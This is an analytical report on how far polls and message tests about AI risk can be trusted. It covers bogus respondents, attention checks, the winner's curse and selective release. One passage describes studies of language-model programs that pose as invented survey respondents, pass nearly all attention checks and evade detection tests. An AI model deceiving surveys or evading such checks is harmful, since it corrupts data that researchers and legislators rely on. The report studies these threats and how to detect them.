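| Share of real respondents who hold the view | Share the survey reports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 86% | 85.2% |

The rare view grows by two-thirds, while the large majority hardly changes. Bogus respondents therefore can't explain why 86% of the voters AIPI polled wanted an off switch, but they could easily produce a headline about a small group with extreme opinions. If a sponsor reported that 8% of Americans would welcome AI replacing humanity, many of those respondents might hold a different view or none.

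Bogus respondents cause the largest errors when a poll measures a rare view within a group they often claim to belong to. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its probability panel the same question a month later, 3% of adults under 30 agreed. If bogus respondents agreed 70% of the time and caused the whole difference, they would have made up about a quarter of those who claimed to be under 30 in the first poll (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 3 ≈ 20).

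False ages also distort comparisons between groups in an experiment. If a quarter of the supposed under-30s are bogus but only 5% of older respondents are, a message that moves genuine respondents in both groups by 4 points will seem to move the under-30s by 3.0 points and the older group by 3.8. A campaign might wrongly conclude that young people are harder to persuade because its survey reached fewer of them than the reported ages suggested.

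Careless respondents also favour answers near the top of a list, as Mercer's question about immigrants showed. Across 13 questions, an answer gained an average of 7 points when it was listed first rather than last. If AIPI always listed the stronger government role second in its federal oversight questions, carelessness may have lowered measured support for oversight by 3 or 4 points compared with a random order, so the likely error is against the sponsor's interest.

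### How attention checks work

The usual attention check gives an instruction that only someone reading the question would follow. Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents to choose "Silver" from a list if they were paying attention. Eighty-four per cent of the bogus respondents did so, and 87% passed a check for answering too quickly. Someone who takes surveys for a living has good reason to learn what these checks look like. Removing everyone who failed either check still left opt-in samples that were 3% to 7% bogus.

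Trap questions about impossible claims work better because they catch people who say yes to seem eligible. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions. After he removed the 18% who failed a trap, only 1% of the rest did. The average advantage of appearing first fell from 7 points to 3 but did not disappear, so some careless people remained.

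Stricter screening isn't always better. Mercer also tried a commercial service that tests people before the survey starts. It flagged nearly half the sample but improved the data overall by only about as much as the trap questions did, so it probably flagged many honest people too. Matching names and addresses to a file of registered voters made the sample worse, because the half of respondents who declined to give their details were more honest than those who agreed. Three per cent of those who declined said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

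A pollster can drop people who fail a check or give their answers less weight. The AI Policy Institute gave them less weight in its June 2026 poll. If 15% of a sample fails and each of those people gets half weight, their share of the result falls to about 8% (0.075/(0.85 + 0.075)).

Reducing the weight of people who fail a check, instead of dropping them, makes sense if the check is unreliable. Real voters get distracted, and dropping everyone who slips could leave a sample that is more patient or better educated than the public. But fraudulent answers can distort the results even at reduced weight. AIPI does not report how many people failed or how much it reduced their weight, and its checks may have been the easy kind that most bogus respondents pass. Publishing its main results with these people at full weight, at reduced weight and left out would show how much the choice matters.

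### Why the check should come before the message

In an experiment, a message may influence who passes a check that comes after it. Excluding people who fail that check can therefore make the message appear to have an effect when it has none, as uneven drop-out can.

Suppose a warning about AI has no effect on anyone's views. Half the sample are sceptics, of whom 20% say they are concerned about AI, and half are worriers, of whom 80% do. After reading, everyone answers a question about what the text said. The warning irritates some sceptics, who skim it and fail, while the control group's text about gardening irritates nobody:

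| | Sceptics who fail | Worriers who fail | Concerned, all respondents | Concerned, after dropping failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30% | 10% | 50% | 54% |
| Gardening text | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The sponsor would report a 4-point rise in concern from a message that had no effect. Giving half weight to the respondents who failed would still leave an apparent effect of nearly 2 points. The bias can also go the other way, for example if the warning upsets worried respondents so much that they stop reading.

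The remedy is to put the attention check before the message, so that the message can't influence who passes, and to keep everyone who passes, whatever they do afterwards. A question after the message is still useful for learning how many people took it in. If 15% ignored the message and the average effect across all respondents was 3.4 points, the effect on those who read it was 3.4/0.85, or 4 points, assuming it had no effect on the rest. A campaign should plan with the 3.4-point figure, since far more than 15% of people will ignore the message outside a survey.

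### An AI service that doesn't exist

Surveys about AI can include a fake answer option to catch unreliable respondents. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point*, a questionnaire published by the research organisation Epoch AI, asks AI users which services they have used in the past month. The options include "Clarity by Axiom AI", which the questionnaire's notes mark as fake. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* includes the same fake service. Respondents who tick it are guessing, careless or lying, although a few may have confused it with a service that has a similar name.

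False claims of use matter because many real AI services have few users. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 members of a probability panel which services they had used in the past week. Three per cent chose Claude, 2% chose Perplexity and fewer than 0.5% chose "Clarity AI", a fake service. If 6% had chosen Clarity, the same share as the Cint respondents who claimed to use Fizzypress, the figures for Claude and Perplexity would have been unreliable. Epoch AI removed the people who chose Clarity before analysing how use of Claude had changed.

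A fictitious answer option is informative only if readers know what happened to the respondents who chose it. In the documentation for *Polling on AI usage* (2026), an October survey on the same panel, Epoch AI originally reported that no respondent had selected the fictitious service. On 1 December, Epoch corrected this, explaining that Ipsos removes such respondents before it delivers the data. The published percentages didn't change, but the absence of these respondents from the delivered data can't show that the sample was free of false claims.

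### Software that takes surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program in which a language model answers surveys as an invented person. The program gives the model the person's age, education, party and other details, along with a record of its earlier answers. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, so trap questions about such feats wouldn't have caught it either. When asked to do things that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, it declined 97.7% of the time. Completing a survey cost about five cents, and a typical survey pays $1.50.

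Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Those polls were nearly tied, however. Erasing AIPI's 59–23 lead for national-security testing would require adding about 360 fake opponents to its 1,007 respondents.

Experiments may be more vulnerable to simulated respondents. Westwood gave his program the study of support for war that Mummolo and Peterson had used to measure demand effects. Their human participants were about 9 points more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy, while the gap among his simulated participants was 34 points. When he asked the program what the study was about, its answer was usually correct. Simulated respondents like these inflate the measured effect, whereas inattentive ones shrink it. If a message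 moves real people by 2 points and simulated respondents by 20, and 5% of the sample is simulated, the measured effect is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9 points.

The main objection to Westwood's study is that passing a survey's checks is easier than getting into a panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey from a supplied link is different from joining a panel, building a credible history and staying undetected. Westwood showed only that a program can do the first. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that sells survey respondents, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is less fair, because he published the code that generates the answers and held back only the part that enters them into a survey. He also says he doesn't believe synthetic respondents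 dominate online panels.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, as probably not written by a human. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

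Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their methods and found higher rates. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. One of these measures typing patterns, for example. They flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five:

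| Source | Respondents | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These are rates of suspicious behaviour, and some of it may not have come from software. A person who looked up answers and pasted them in could also fail, and nobody was supervising the online respondents. The samples are also small. The Cint sample had 76 people, so its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%. AIPI also buys from Cint, though perhaps not through the same service. But both studies found Mechanical Turk far worse than every other source they tested, which is a reason to distrust recent message tests that recruited there.

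Fake respondents may be a particular problem when the subject is AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Flagged respondents gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the others. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person, and removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22. People who use AI to complete surveys presumably dislike it less than most, and software posing as a person may give similarly favorable answers. If that carries over to questions about risk, contaminated samples would make the public look less worried than it is.

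An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and earned a reward of $1, so nobody could use it to make money. A political operator might accept that loss. Faking 360 opponents would cost about $2,200, although the operator would also need hundreds of accounts that the panel trusted. Probability panels are much safer because nobody can volunteer to join. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy estimates that cheating on Pew's panel could earn someone about $22 a month.

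Real people also use chatbots to help them answer. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Chatbot use probably does little to distort answers to a tick-box question about concern. It matters more when a sponsor reads written comments to learn how people talk about AI, since some of the phrases may come from a chatbot.

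### When a language model plays the voter

Some organisations deliberately use simulated respondents. They describe a voter to a language model, show it a message and ask how that voter would react. The method doesn't deceive the sponsor, and it is fast and almost free. But its results are predictions of how people would react, and should be trusted only as far as such predictions have been shown to be accurate.

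Safe to Say, a publication that gives talking points to people who campaign for AI governance, tests its recommendations on "modeled audience panels" of congressional staff, reporters and voters. In one example, it replaces a complaint that technology companies are buying elections with the message that every industry meets safety standards, while the AI industry spent $175 million on political committees instead. Safe to Say reports that a key phrase survived three simulated retellings and that the final message "changes minds". The simulation shows only that a model produced favourable reactions when asked to imagine these audiences, and can't show that the message changes real people's minds.

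Safe to Say also relies on research with real people. It cites an unnamed study of 60,000 participants for the claim that saying "standards" instead of "ban" gains 9 to 20 points of support. That may be true, but a ban and a standard are different policies, so a campaigner who wants a ban can't get one by changing the word. In AIPI's poll, many voters wanted guardrails and rejected a ban when they could choose between them.

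Studies that compare simulated respondents with real people suggest caution. Kennedy says that language models tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much people disagree. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, found that models gave inconsistent answers and didn't behave like people even in a simple scenario. More detailed voter profiles may help. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues that demographic facts alone often don't capture people's opinions, and adds attitudes and moral views to the profiles. But a sponsor that has this information about its audience has usually surveyed real people already.

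Westwood's experiments are relevant too, although he wasn't trying to reproduce public opinion. In the study of war, his program got the direction of the effect right but made it nearly four times too large. When asked in 2025 about the 2028 presidential election, only 4% of its characters were unsure how they would vote. It also never agreed with two statements on a scale that measures people's wish for chaos, probably because the model's developer had trained it to avoid such views. Such a model could be a poor stand-in for angry voters, whose reactions a campaign may most need to know.

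Running more simulations doesn't solve these problems. Ten thousand simulated voters would give a margin of error of about 1 point under the usual formula, but that margin would describe only how precisely the sponsor had measured the model's output. If the model exaggerates the effect of every message about AI, the average effect across all ten thousand will be too large.

A sponsor that publishes simulated results should say beside each number that it is simulated, and shouldn't call it a percentage of voters. It should name the model and version, print the instructions and audience descriptions, and say how many times it ran each message. Most importantly, it should report how well the same set-up predicted results from real people. To check this, it could simulate 20 messages already tested on people against a control group and compare the two sets of effects. The human results should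 be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may be reproducing results from that data.

Until a sponsor has done this, simulated audiences are best used only for early drafts. They can reveal an objection the writer hadn't considered, as a dial test can, and a misleading result does little harm if the sponsor then tests the message on people.

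## Which results sponsors publish

A sponsor can put fair questions to real, attentive people, report the numbers accurately, and still mislead readers through what it releases and when. It can keep a whole study private, or leave out some of the questions or messages. It can also choose which figure or subgroup to put in the headline and which day to release the results.

Suppose a group runs the same poll four times while opinion stays the same, and releases only the most favourable result. If each poll has a standard error of 2.1 points, as AIPI's June 2026 poll seems to have, the highest of the four will be about 2.2 points above the truth on average. Readers could check the questionnaire, the sample and the arithmetic and find nothing wrong. The margin of error wouldn't help them either, because it covers chance error in a single poll and doesn't account for the sponsor choosing the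 best of four.

Leaving out questions can mislead readers more than chance variation does, because changes in wording often move answers further. AIPI published all eight of its questions on federal oversight, which drew between 59% and 78% support, averaging 67%. Had it published only the question with the most support, readers would have seen a genuine result, but one 11 points above the average.

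Subgroups give sponsors even more results to choose from. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's 82-page companion to the June poll, reports each answer for 18 overlapping groups, by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. The poll had at least 21 questions about AI, so there are at least 378 sets of results. The Hispanic column covers 55 people. If weighting reduces precision as much there as in the whole poll, the column's margin of error is about plus or minus 18 points. A sponsor looking for a surprising headline could easily find one in a column that small, but the result might not appear in the next poll.

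The political science blog Mischiefs of Faction found that nonpartisan pollsters produced most of the polls in the final weeks of close Senate races in 2018. In 2022, partisan organisations produced a large majority of these late polls, with almost two pro-Republican polls for every pro-Democratic one. Each poll may have been sound, but anyone who averaged the latest figures was relying heavily on what partisan groups had chosen to release.

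### The best of 18 messages

A sponsor that honestly reports its best message will usually overstate that message's effect. Suppose a sponsor tests 18 messages, the number the Seismic Foundation ranked, but measures each one's effect against a control group. All 18 actually raise concern about AI by 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. By luck, some messages will seem to do nothing and others will seem to raise concern by 4 or 5 points.

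According to the table in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, the highest of 18 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. So:

expected exaggeration = 1.82 × 2 = 3.6 points

On average, the sponsor will announce that its best message raises concern by 5.6 points, when the true figure is 2. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. The economist Isaiah Andrews described the same effect in social programmes, telling MIT News that if all of them work equally well, one will still look better by chance, and people will tend to pick that one.

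The 3.6-point figure applies if the errors in the 18 estimates are independent. But most sponsors compare every message with the same control group. An unusual control group raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't affect which message wins. If the control group is the same size as each message group, it contributes half of each estimate's variance, and the exaggeration falls to 1.82 × 2/√2, or 2.6 points.

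Few sponsors could afford a sample large enough for a standard error of 2 points. When opinion is almost evenly split, that takes about 1,250 people per group, or nearly 24,000 for a test of 18 messages and a control group. If a sponsor divided a sample of Seismic's size among those 19 groups, each would have 56 people. If all 18 messages were equally effective, the top-scoring one would then look about 12 points better than it is.

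A significance test doesn't solve the problem. If none of the messages had any effect, each would have a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly persuasive. Across 18 independent tests, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.975¹⁸, or 37%. A sponsor could then publish only that message's result, which would be statistically significant even though the message had no effect.

Picking the message that scores highest in a test can still be the right decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the loss from choosing the wrong option from the error in estimating how well the chosen one works. Suppose message A really raises concern by 3 points and message B by 2, but in the test A scores 2.5 and B scores 5. The campaign picks B and loses 1 point by not using A, while its estimate for B is 3 points too high. In the paper's simulations, picking the option with the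 highest raw result worked best, but the raw result was the best estimate of the winner's effect only when the options differed a lot. A campaign can use the raw ranking to decide what to broadcast, but it shouldn't publish the raw figure for the winner.

### Shrinking the winner and testing it again

Shrinkage corrects for luck by pulling every estimate towards the average of all the messages:

shrunk estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

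w = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects. If all the messages are equally effective, τ and w are both zero, and every message's estimate becomes the average. The winner's estimate in the example would drop from 5.6 points to about 2. If the true effects vary widely compared with the standard error, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change.

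A sponsor can estimate τ by checking whether its results vary more than chance would produce, but one test gives only a rough estimate. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) provide a better guide to typical values in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*. They analysed 146 randomised experiments that 51 American campaigns ran through the technology company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They had every Swayable experiment that met their criteria, regardless of its result, so no campaign could withhold an embarrassing one.

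The advertisements had small effects on how people said they would vote, and the effects differed by even less. For the 2018 races, Hewitt and colleagues gave the standard deviation of the true effects as 1.5 points in their text, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The last two columns below apply their figures to a campaign that tests 18 advertisements with a standard error of 2 points each, assuming independent errors and bell curves throughout:

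| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Best of 18, as measured | Its true effect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 6.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |

In a year like 2020, the campaign would report an effect of 4 or 5 points when the actual effect was about 1. The advertisement that won its test would do hardly better than one picked at random.

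These figures may not apply to AI risk messages. Hewitt and colleagues studied only videos for or against candidates, all from Democratic or other left-leaning groups, and excluded issue advertisements. People may have weaker views on AI than on Donald Trump, which would make them easier to persuade. Four of the eight authors also have a financial interest in Swayable, although the others analysed the data independently. Still, a sponsor that reports that one AI message did far better than the rest should explain why its messages vary so much more in their effects than campaign advertisements do.

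*Making megastudies more effective* (Bowen, Green and Simmons, 2022) shows how much shrinkage can matter in a real test. Researchers had sent each patient one of 19 text messages encouraging them to get a flu vaccine, with about 2,365 people per group. In the control group, 42% got vaccinated. The messages raised this by 2.1 percentage points on average and the best one raised it by 4.6, so the best message looked more than twice as effective as the average one.

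Bowen and colleagues then simulated 19 people flipping identical coins, each with a 44.1% chance of heads. On average, the luckiest flipper seemed to beat the control coin by 4.0 points, close to the winning text message's 4.6. The model that best predicted results it wasn't fitted to shrank the messages' differences from the average by 85%, which would cut the winner's effect to about 2.5 points.

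The right amount of shrinkage varies from study to study. In a similar test of 22 messages on 680,000 Walmart customers, the best model shrank the differences by only 7%. Ten of the 11 strongest messages involved texting people on more than one day, and the study was large enough to detect this pattern. But among the messages sent over several days, Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell which was best, even with more than 300,000 people.

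Shrinkage requires readers to trust the sponsor's choice of statistical model. Retesting is easier to explain. The sponsor picks a winner from the first sample, then compares it with a control group using new participants. The luck that helped the message win doesn't carry over, so the second estimate is right on average. Bowen and colleagues note that later research on the flu messages suggested the winning wording worked no better than simply telling patients a vaccine was available.

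The sponsor should publish the retest's estimate by itself, because averaging it with the first estimate would bring back part of the exaggeration. Before seeing the retest's results, the sponsor should also promise to publish them. If it retests five promising messages and reports only the most successful, the published estimate will again tend to be too high, because it was chosen for being the highest.

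### What the Chamber and Blue Rose released

The California Chamber of Commerce got its poll on SB 1047 into Politico's California newsletter just before the legislature's final votes. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber had not yet published the full results and quietly added them later that day. Until then, the newsletter's readers could learn that opponents of the bill outnumbered supporters among likely voters, but they couldn't look up the question about startups and "state bureaucrats" that had produced this result. The newsletter did mention that other polls had found very different views.

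The delay of a few hours in releasing the questions mattered more than it would for an academic paper, because legislators were about to vote. Bold Decision had finished its interviews on 12 August, so the Chamber could have released the questions with the headline. The Chamber later published the exact wording, and critics then used it against the poll.

Rosenblatt presents the five questions in his memo as "key highlights", and outsiders can't tell whether Bold Decision asked any others about AI. He also overstates the results when he writes that likely voters generally feel positive about AI. Only 33% held a positive view, while 26% held a negative one and 41% were neutral or had no opinion.

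Blue Rose Research withheld much more of its evidence. The last slide of its March 2026 report on AI and the cost of living plots the effects of over a thousand videos on support for Democrats, one dot per video. Blue Rose concludes that "AI-specific populism" works better than other topics. Most of the videos have no name or transcript, and the slide gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If a thousand videos were equally effective, the highest estimate would on average be about 3.2 standard errors too high, so the dots furthest to the right are the most likely to be overestimates.

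An average over many videos on one topic is less affected by chance than the result for any single video, and the conclusion could well be correct. But Blue Rose doesn't report how many videos each topic had, or whether it chose the topics before seeing the results. Hewitt and colleagues also found little support for general rules about what makes an advertisement work. They made 39 checks of whether features such as tone or messenger predicted an advertisement's success in different kinds of election, and only one feature did so consistently, on one of two measures.

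The one transcript on the slide opens with the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and continues with a promise of a guaranteed job, protected income of up to $250,000, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. Blue Rose offers it as an example of bold solutions that persuade. But if viewers responded to the forecast, which ITIF says has no credible basis, an honest campaigner can learn little about the policies from the video's success. Testing a version without the forecast would have separated its effect from that of the policies. Blue Rose may have tested one among its thousand videos, but readers can't find it.

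The firm has published message results in a more useful form. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared in the same month for the climate coalition America Is All In, prints seven messages for candidates for governor with the effect and percentile of each:

| Message | Rise in support | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions | 1.9 points | 95th |
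| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 points | 92nd |
| Protect artists and other creative workers | 1.3 points | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | 1.3 points | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" over data centres | 0.6 points | 30th |
| Oppose data centres that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 points | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 points | 20th |

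Here readers can at least see which messages won and lost, but they still don't get margins of error. The percentiles suggest why these matter. If the effects follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.5 points between the 20th and 95th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A simple experiment with opinion near an even split would need about 7,000 people per message to reduce chance variation to that size. With fewer people, chance alone could produce this much spread among equally good messages. Blue Rose may have used a more efficient design or already shrunk its estimates, but it gives no details.

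The attack on billionaires did poorly in this set, while populism about AI did best among the videos. Both results can be true, because one test used short texts about data centres and the other used videos, at least one of them about jobs. A campaigner who read only one of the two reports would probably be too sure about how well populism works.

### Headline figures and full toplines

ITIF complained that Blue Rose led with the 69% figure on AI smarter than humans and buried the even split between optimists and pessimists. The summary at the front of the slides leads with two other results, 57% and 79%, and includes neither of the ones ITIF cited. ITIF was wrong about which number came first, but the most balanced result is indeed missing from the part most people will read.

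ITIF missed a mismatch between Blue Rose's summary and its slides. In the summary, Blue Rose reports that 57% of Americans say the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. The only matching result in the slides is the 57% who thought AI was advancing too fast, and a person can think that without feeling unable to keep up. Unless the number comes from a question that Blue Rose left out, the summary misdescribes it.

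ITIF would have had a stronger case against Blue Rose's slides for America Is All In. The first takeaway is that nearly seven in ten people believe AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society, but the question was about what would happen *if AI became more intelligent than humans*. The slides also leave out a question on which only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact. That omission makes the public look less pessimistic than the full results would.

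In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) made its headlines much easier to check by releasing full toplines and crosstabs alongside its report. In one chart title, AIPI claimed that, among Republicans, "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The chart contains eight measures, the lowest at 66%, but the toplines include five other oversight questions on which Republican support was below 65%. It was 61% for government-led safety standards, 49% for shared international standards, and between 62% and 64% for the other three. AIPI wasn't hiding the 61% and the 49%, which it printed in a chart one page earlier. A journalist who copied the title would still have published something false, and anyone with the toplines could correct it.

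This kind of disclosure lets readers see selective reporting within a survey, but not whether the sponsor has other surveys it never released. Readers also have to trust the sponsor that the toplines are complete. The split-sample experiments are missing from AIPI's toplines, perhaps because AIPI described the survey loosely or held some results back. Still, readers of AIPI's June poll can catch a misleading headline in minutes, which the Chamber's first readers and Blue Rose's readers could not.

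### How far released polls lean

No study appears to have measured how much selective release distorts published tests of AI risk messages. Doing so would require comparing published and unpublished results in a complete archive like Swayable's. The closest evidence comes from election polls, because their errors can be measured against the election results.

The forecaster Silver reports in *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* that the presidential polls campaigns choose to release lean towards their own candidate by about 3 points on average, and polls for lower offices by somewhat more. In the worst case he cites, Eric Cantor's campaign released a poll showing him 34 points ahead in a 2014 Republican primary in Virginia, which he lost by 11.

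The 3-point lean comes partly from selective release and partly from errors in the polls themselves. After the 2012 election, a reporter obtained Mitt Romney's private polls, which had overstated his position by an average of almost 5 points. Public polls had also leaned his way that year, but by less. Silver argues that campaign staff tend to believe in their candidate and that pollsters don't like giving the boss bad news.

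The 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Michigan shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Abdul El-Sayed beat Haley Stevens by one point in August, after polls affiliated with his campaign had forecast a double-digit win, according to Washington Monthly (2026). Several independent polls late in the race had similar results to his campaign's. Selective release can't explain why the independent polls were wrong too, unless the pollsters were influenced by the campaign's figures.

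Released polls that favor the sponsor's side can also pick the right winner. In the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, Republican-aligned pollsters released 37 polls of swing states, and 30 had Trump ahead, compared with only about half of the nonpartisan polls, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Trump then won all seven swing states. A sponsor's interest is a reason to expect a lean, but one election result can't show whether the sponsor chose which polls to release or was just right about the race.

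The gap can be wider on questions of opinion, and there is no election result to check the polls against. In *How to rig a polling average*, Morris found that over one month, eight pollsters he counts as partisan put Trump's net approval (approval minus disapproval) 9 points higher than other pollsters did. If approval and disapproval contributed equally to that gap, each would differ by about 4.5 points.

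The lean of 3 or 4 points that Silver measured wouldn't overturn majorities as large as AIPI's. But a sponsor has more freedom over the wording of an AI poll than of an election poll, where the names on the ballot fix most of the question. Support for SB 1047 was 28% in one poll and 77% in another. A group that commissioned several wordings and released only the one it liked best could shift the result by far more than 3 or 4 points.

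### When self-interest protects the number

Campaign pollsters have a good answer to the suspicion that sponsors manipulate their results. Most private tests exist to guide decisions, and a campaign that deceives itself will waste money and may lose. *In defense of internal polling* (Askarinam, 2024) quotes the analyst Nathan Gonzales as saying that private pollsters have more "skin in the game" than media pollsters, because clients drop firms whose numbers are wrong. After Cantor's defeat, Republican strategists tried to steer clients away from his pollster, McLaughlin & Associates, but Trump still hired the firm in 2016.

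The archive that Hewitt and colleagues studied supports part of this defence. Advertisements were commonly about 50% more or less effective than the average, and the researchers calculate that a Senate campaign could sensibly spend more than a tenth of its media budget on finding the better ones. A campaign with that much at stake has a strong reason to use a proper control group and honest questions.

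But sponsors have more incentive to get some numbers right than others. A campaign choosing between two advertisements only needs to know which is better, and it can usually learn that even from a panel that overstates concern about AI. Silver says message testers look for the direction of an effect and don't care about the toplines. The sponsor could then publish a topline as evidence of public opinion, even though nobody had needed it to be accurate.

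The winner's curse also goes uncorrected in this way. If 18 messages are equally good, a campaign loses nothing by running the one that scored highest by chance, so it may never notice that the estimate was nearly three times too high. The error would hurt the campaign only if it used the estimate to decide how much to spend, since it would then pay for an effect it didn't get.

Sponsors have the least self-interested reason to want an accurate poll when they commission it for publication. An advocacy group that overstates support for an AI bill may help it pass, and a business lobby that overstates opposition may help defeat it. Neither has to base its own decisions on the number. Legislators bear the consequences of the error, and usually no later vote by the public reveals it.

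Sponsors choose which private polls to release, so even accurate polls can give a selective picture. Natalie Jackson, a Democratic pollster, told Askarinam that all such polls aim to be accurate, but that campaigns are probably strategic about which ones they make public. Bernie Moreno's Ohio Senate campaign, for example, released a poll showing him ahead in the Republican primary. In the accompanying memo, it disclosed that he had done worse in an earlier poll, which it never published. Askarinam advises reading a released poll as a plausible best case for the candidate.

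Readers can put more trust in a published result from an AI message test if the sponsor committed its own money based on that result, or promised to publish it before knowing what it was. An organisation could show that it had committed money this way by releasing the test behind an advertising campaign, including the messages it tried but didn't run.

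## Preregistration, peer review and how academic studies compare

Academic researchers can preregister a study by posting their hypotheses, questions and planned analysis on a public website that records the date, before they see any data. Readers can later compare the plan with the published results. Peer review usually comes after the analysis, when a journal asks independent experts to criticise a manuscript and uses their advice to decide whether to publish it. These two safeguards are a good reason to expect academic tests of AI risk messages to be more reliable than sponsors' tests, but they protect against only some errors.

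### What preregistration fixes

Suppose a warning about AI has no effect on anyone. A researcher measures concern, support for a new law and willingness to sign a petition. She can analyse each outcome among all respondents, Democrats, Republicans or independents, and she can keep or exclude people who read the warning very quickly. That gives her 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of producing a false positive, and all were independent, then:

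chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

The real figure would be lower because the analyses share many of the same people, but it would still be well above 5%. Even an honest researcher may decide, after seeing the results, that fast readers were careless and that the petition was always the most important outcome. Preregistration makes her choose an outcome, a group and an exclusion rule before she knows which will look best. She can still report the other analyses if she labels them exploratory.

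The Seismic Foundation's ranking of 18 messages shows why preregistration matters. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, that those aged 35 to 44 were more attentive to mental health, and that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. They attribute the last result to "a security-oriented worldview". That may be right, but with six themes and many groups, some such patterns will appear by chance, and explanations are easy to think of afterwards. The result for Trump voters would be much more convincing if the researchers had predicted it in a dated document before collecting the data.

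Preregistering a bad plan doesn't improve it. The California Chamber of Commerce could have preregistered its question about startups and "state bureaucrats", interviewed the same voters and published the same 28% as planned. Researchers can also preregister a poor panel or a rating scale that doesn't measure persuasion. If they commit only to testing whether a message "raises concern", without specifying the question or the exclusion rule, they can still choose among many analyses.

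### What reviewers can catch

Reviewers are most useful for finding claims that the evidence doesn't support. Seismic released its paper as a preprint, without waiting for peer review, 20 days after its fieldwork ended. A competent reviewer would probably have noticed that the abstract's claim about "all demographics" conflicts with the detailed results, and might also have asked why a section called "Experimental validation" describes no control group.

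Peer reviewers usually see a study too late to change the questions or the sample. They rarely repeat the analysis, and they can't tell from a manuscript how many respondents were fake. They also see only the studies that researchers choose to submit.

Some journals offer registered reports, which avoid several of these problems. Reviewers criticise the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. A reviewer could object to a loaded question while there was still time to rewrite it.

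### The polling industry's counterpart

AAPOR, the pollsters' professional body, runs a *Transparency Initiative* whose members promise to disclose how they carried out each survey they publish, including who paid for it, where the sample came from, how they weighted it and how they checked data quality. They must also publish the exact wording of any question they report results for, along with anything respondents saw beforehand that could reasonably have influenced their answers. A member that published the Chamber's poll would have had to release the passage about prosperity and jobs at the same time as the result on the bill.

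Membership is free. An applicant submits two sample reports, and two reviewers check them, which takes about a month. Every two years, the initiative asks members for two recent reports. AAPOR's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) counts 84 members and 37 of these reviews over the year. The initiative doesn't seem to be growing, since AAPOR (2021) reported more than 90 members.

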